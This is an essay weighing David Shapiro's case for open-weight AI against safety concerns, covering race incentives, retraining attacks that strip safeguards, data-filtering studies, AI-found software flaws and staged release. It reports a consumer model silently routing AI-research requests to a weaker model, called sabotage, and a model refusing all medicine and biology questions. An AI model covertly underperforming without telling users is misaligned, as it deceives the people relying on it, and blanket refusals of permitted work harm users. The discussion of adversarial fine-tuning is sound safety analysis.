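Shapiro calls competition that pushes developers to sacrifice safety for speed a "terminal race condition". Suppose two equally good labs are competing for a prize worth V. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A lab that skips its safety tests while its rival does them wins with a higher probability, q, but loses c on average to accidents. Skipping the tests is worthwhile whenever (q − ½)V is greater than c. With a prize of 100 and q at 0.7, a lab will rush unless it expects to lose more than 20 to accidents. Its rival has the same incentive, so both rush, and each is back to winning half the time, with more accidents. The lab also counts only its own losses in c, not the damage to everyone else.

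Open weights affect the reward for rushing in two ways. They shrink the prize (V), since the winner can't charge much for something that rivals give away (Shapiro's bear case for OpenAI rests on this). But published weights and methods also help laggards catch up, and in a close race a little saved time is more likely to decide the winner, which raises q. If V falls from 100 to 50 while q rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the reward is still 20. The two effects cancel out in this invented example, and theory alone can't settle whether open weights slow a race or speed it up.

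Transparency about research lets each of two rival labs see whether the other is cutting corners and respond in kind, which makes cutting corners less attractive. But a lab that could win outright within months might finish before its rival had changed course. So transparency should help most if AI develops gradually, as Shapiro expects, and least in a "fast takeoff", in which self-improving AI accelerates beyond anyone's control, a scenario he ridicules in *Anthropic thinks FOOM is near* (2026).

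Some people who fear a fast takeoff also want transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. Lawfare, which interviewed him about it, describes a scenario in which America and China open their AI research to each other to prevent a race. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, treats this openness as the plan's main mechanism. Each side would see what the other is working on and object to what it doesn't like, and the two might agree to ban it.

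Kokotajlo wants transparency so that countries can slow down together, while Shapiro's title pairs transparency with going faster. Publishing everything, including model weights, could wreck the AI 2040 plan, because a third country could then build what two others had agreed to ban.

Shapiro's belief that nobody can stop the race is also less widely shared inside the labs than he might expect. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that on July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They describe much the same problem as Shapiro, with competitive pressure as one of its main causes, but they think governments could develop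 the tools to pace AI development, which don't exist yet.

### Do many eyes find the faults?

Supporters of openness also argue that outsiders catch mistakes a developer misses. GATO's community made this argument in 2023, and it is central to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated July 24, 2026, that Microsoft organized and 235 companies signed. The signers argue that criminals can breach or misuse closed models too, that those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

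Ordinary software offers a way to check whether transparency improves safety, because some of it has been public for decades. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In *Project Glasswing*, on his daveshap Substack, Shapiro highlights a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library. Automated tests had run FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Both projects are open source, so anyone could have read the code during that time. Openness gave people the chance to find the flaws, but it took a closed model far more capable than previous reviewers to find them.

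Weights are harder to inspect than code. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads FFmpeg line by line. Researchers who have the weights can instead experiment on the model by retraining it, observing its internal activity, or removing its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. A closed lab can let outsiders do some of this too, but it decides who gets access.

Researchers who run a downloaded model also know which model is answering them. According to Shapiro's essay on FOOM, when Fable, the consumer version of Mythos, detected that someone was doing advanced AI research, it silently sent the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. He calls this deliberate sabotage. Shapiro doesn't make the point about downloaded models himself, and his complaint doesn't depend on it, since Anthropic could have addressed much of the complaint by telling users about the switch.

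### What a developer gives up

A closed developer can still withdraw its model after launch, and the same essay gives the best example. Amazon researchers reported a vulnerability in the model to the US government, which asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Shapiro, Anthropic declined, and the Commerce Department then gave it 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. Anthropic took the model down for everyone.

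For people who want open weights, this shows how quickly customers can lose a model they depend on, and Willison thinks it helps to explain the July letter. But it also means that a government worried about a closed model can have it switched off the same day. Nobody could have switched off K3 after July 27. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi discusses a proposed rule that would require developers to be able to shut their models down, with fines of around $20 million a day. He points out that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch", so they in effect get special treatment for being less safe in this respect.

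The developer also can't see what people do with the model. A company that serves a closed model can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and keep records for the police. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, from April 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that open-weight models would catch up at finding software bugs in "something like six months". Then, he said, every ransomware criminal could find and exploit bugs cheaply and without leaving traces. This is slightly too strong for the largest models, because few criminals own 20 accelerators. Many would have to rent K3 from a company that could monitor them, unless they rented the bare hardware and ran their own copy.

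Retraining can remove a model's refusals as easily as it can remove the heuristic imperatives. Shapiro shares the concern behind this objection, so he can't dismiss it as a fantasy of "Doomers". In the FOOM essay he writes that he takes AI risks seriously, "including cyberweapons, bioweapons", and he criticizes Anthropic for releasing a model after spending weeks calling it a cyberweapon. Yet he complains that Fable refused to discuss medicine or biology at all. He is probably right that the filter was too broad, but a determined user could remove any filter from an open-weight release.

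### Can safeguards survive retraining?

If retraining can restore a dangerous skill that a model has been trained not to show, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

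That is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants both open weights and safety, but it has a serious limit. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps against someone who needs the model to supply the knowledge, but much less against someone who already has the documents and needs help understanding them. The models were also small, about a four-hundredth the size of K3, and larger ones may be better at inferring what the filter removed.

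Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, as they feared others would do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the experiment. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. The researchers found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, but they found no substantial advance. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

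Testing the worst case first makes sense when a release is permanent. But an attacker in 2027 will have better training methods and tools than OpenAI's researchers had in 2025, and can apply them to the same weights. Comparing each new model with those already available can also let risk build up across releases. If ten labs in turn each release a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test, and the tenth may be far more dangerous than anyone would have accepted at the start.

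Moonshot has since tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, targeting hacking instead of biology. Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

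The filtering doubled the share of test tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter if those were the most dangerous tasks. But the filtered open-weight model was still far better at hacking than the one before. A likely reason is that hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a model that understands code well enough to fix it will often understand how to break it. By contrast, a developer can leave out specialist facts about pathogens and still sell a good assistant.

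### A head start for defenders

Shapiro's best answer to the hacking risk is that defenders can use the same models. In his Glasswing essay, he draws on his years in corporate IT to explain why attackers benefit first. A lone hacker can start scanning immediately, while a large company has to deal with suppliers, approvals and inertia. In the long run, though, he thinks defenders have "the home field advantage". Software suppliers can use AI to harden their products before shipping them, and internal teams can use it to read logs and run checks that people forget. He writes that a script can run every five minutes without the boredom a person would feel, and that adding a model lets it also recognize threats nobody has written a rule for.

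Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* offered Mythos to organizations responsible for critical software, to give these defenders "a head start". Shapiro counts 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 others. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. At the time, it had no plans to release the model generally.

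Shapiro approved of Glasswing, writing that it showed "responsible deployment and maximum capability can coexist". This is the clearest view he has given of how a company should handle a model it considers dangerous, and the model was closed. He doesn't discuss whether Anthropic should ever release the weights, but the plan he praises depends on withholding them at least for a while, because defenders would have no head start if attackers could download the same model on the same day.

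The value of a head start depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Shapiro's essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two of its models a set of Firefox bugs that the browser's developers had already patched, and asked for working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Attackers can learn from a patch where the bug was, and a model like Mythos lets them exploit it much sooner on computers that haven't been updated.

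Something like this happened with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. TechTarget later reported that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

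The defenders had the advantage that time. AI had helped them find flaws that criminals might have found first. But a website whose owner installed updates once a month could have been exposed for 25 days or more after working attacks existed. AI can do little about that delay until the owner trusts it to install the fixes too.

The researchers who found the PHP flaws used closed models, so the episode is evidence that AI helps defenders, but only weak evidence that open weights do. Open weights would matter more to people who aren't on a partner list at a company like Anthropic. The maintainers of a small open-source project, for example, could download a model and run it on their own code, though criminals would get the model at the same time.

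Shapiro's argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and people die in the meantime. Those defending against a biological attack don't have the home-field advantage he describes. This is a large gap in his position, because he names bioweapons among the risks he takes seriously.

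### When should a developer release the weights?

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, the model that brought Shapiro into the field. In 2019 it published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse after each. Moonshot's stages are much shorter. It offered K3.1 Pro as an online service for only 12 days before releasing the weights, which is long enough to find embarrassing failures but hardly enough to learn whether criminals can use the model for something new.

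A longer delay in a staged release would give defenders a longer head start. Astral Codex Ten estimated in August 2026 that the best closed models had been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so defenders with access to closed models already get roughly that long. Six months is enough time to patch a browser that updates itself, but not hospital equipment that nobody has patched since it was installed. Developers could agree on longer delays for models that are especially good at hacking, but a developer that broke the agreement would win users from the others, which would push them to race again.

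Anthropic says it supports open-weights models as long as they don't have dangerous capabilities. It didn't sign the July letter, but three days later it said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments overtaking America. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The letter's signers had defended distillation as a normal and useful technique.

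Even this moderate-sounding threshold may not leave much to release. Astral Codex Ten reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and noted that Anthropic hadn't said what should happen then. K3.1 Pro's 81% suggests that a year may have been too long an estimate. Unless filtering improves a great deal, a strict threshold for hacking would effectively ban the open release of the best models. A threshold for biology looks more workable, because *Deep Ignorance* suggests that developers can remove much of the dangerous knowledge without making the model useless for other work.

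Astral Codex Ten favors waiting before restricting open AI. It argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly to them, so a few expensive hacks would bring restrictions long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and nobody died in the median incident on Wikipedia's list. AI would presumably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths would serve as a warning. The post concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might not be an attack between those two points.

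Another problem with waiting is that a ban would only stop the next release. The model that caused the first disaster would still be on the attackers' computers. For hacking, that may be tolerable, because defenders can repair the flaws that an old model can find. But an old model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen would stay dangerous for as long as anyone kept a copy.
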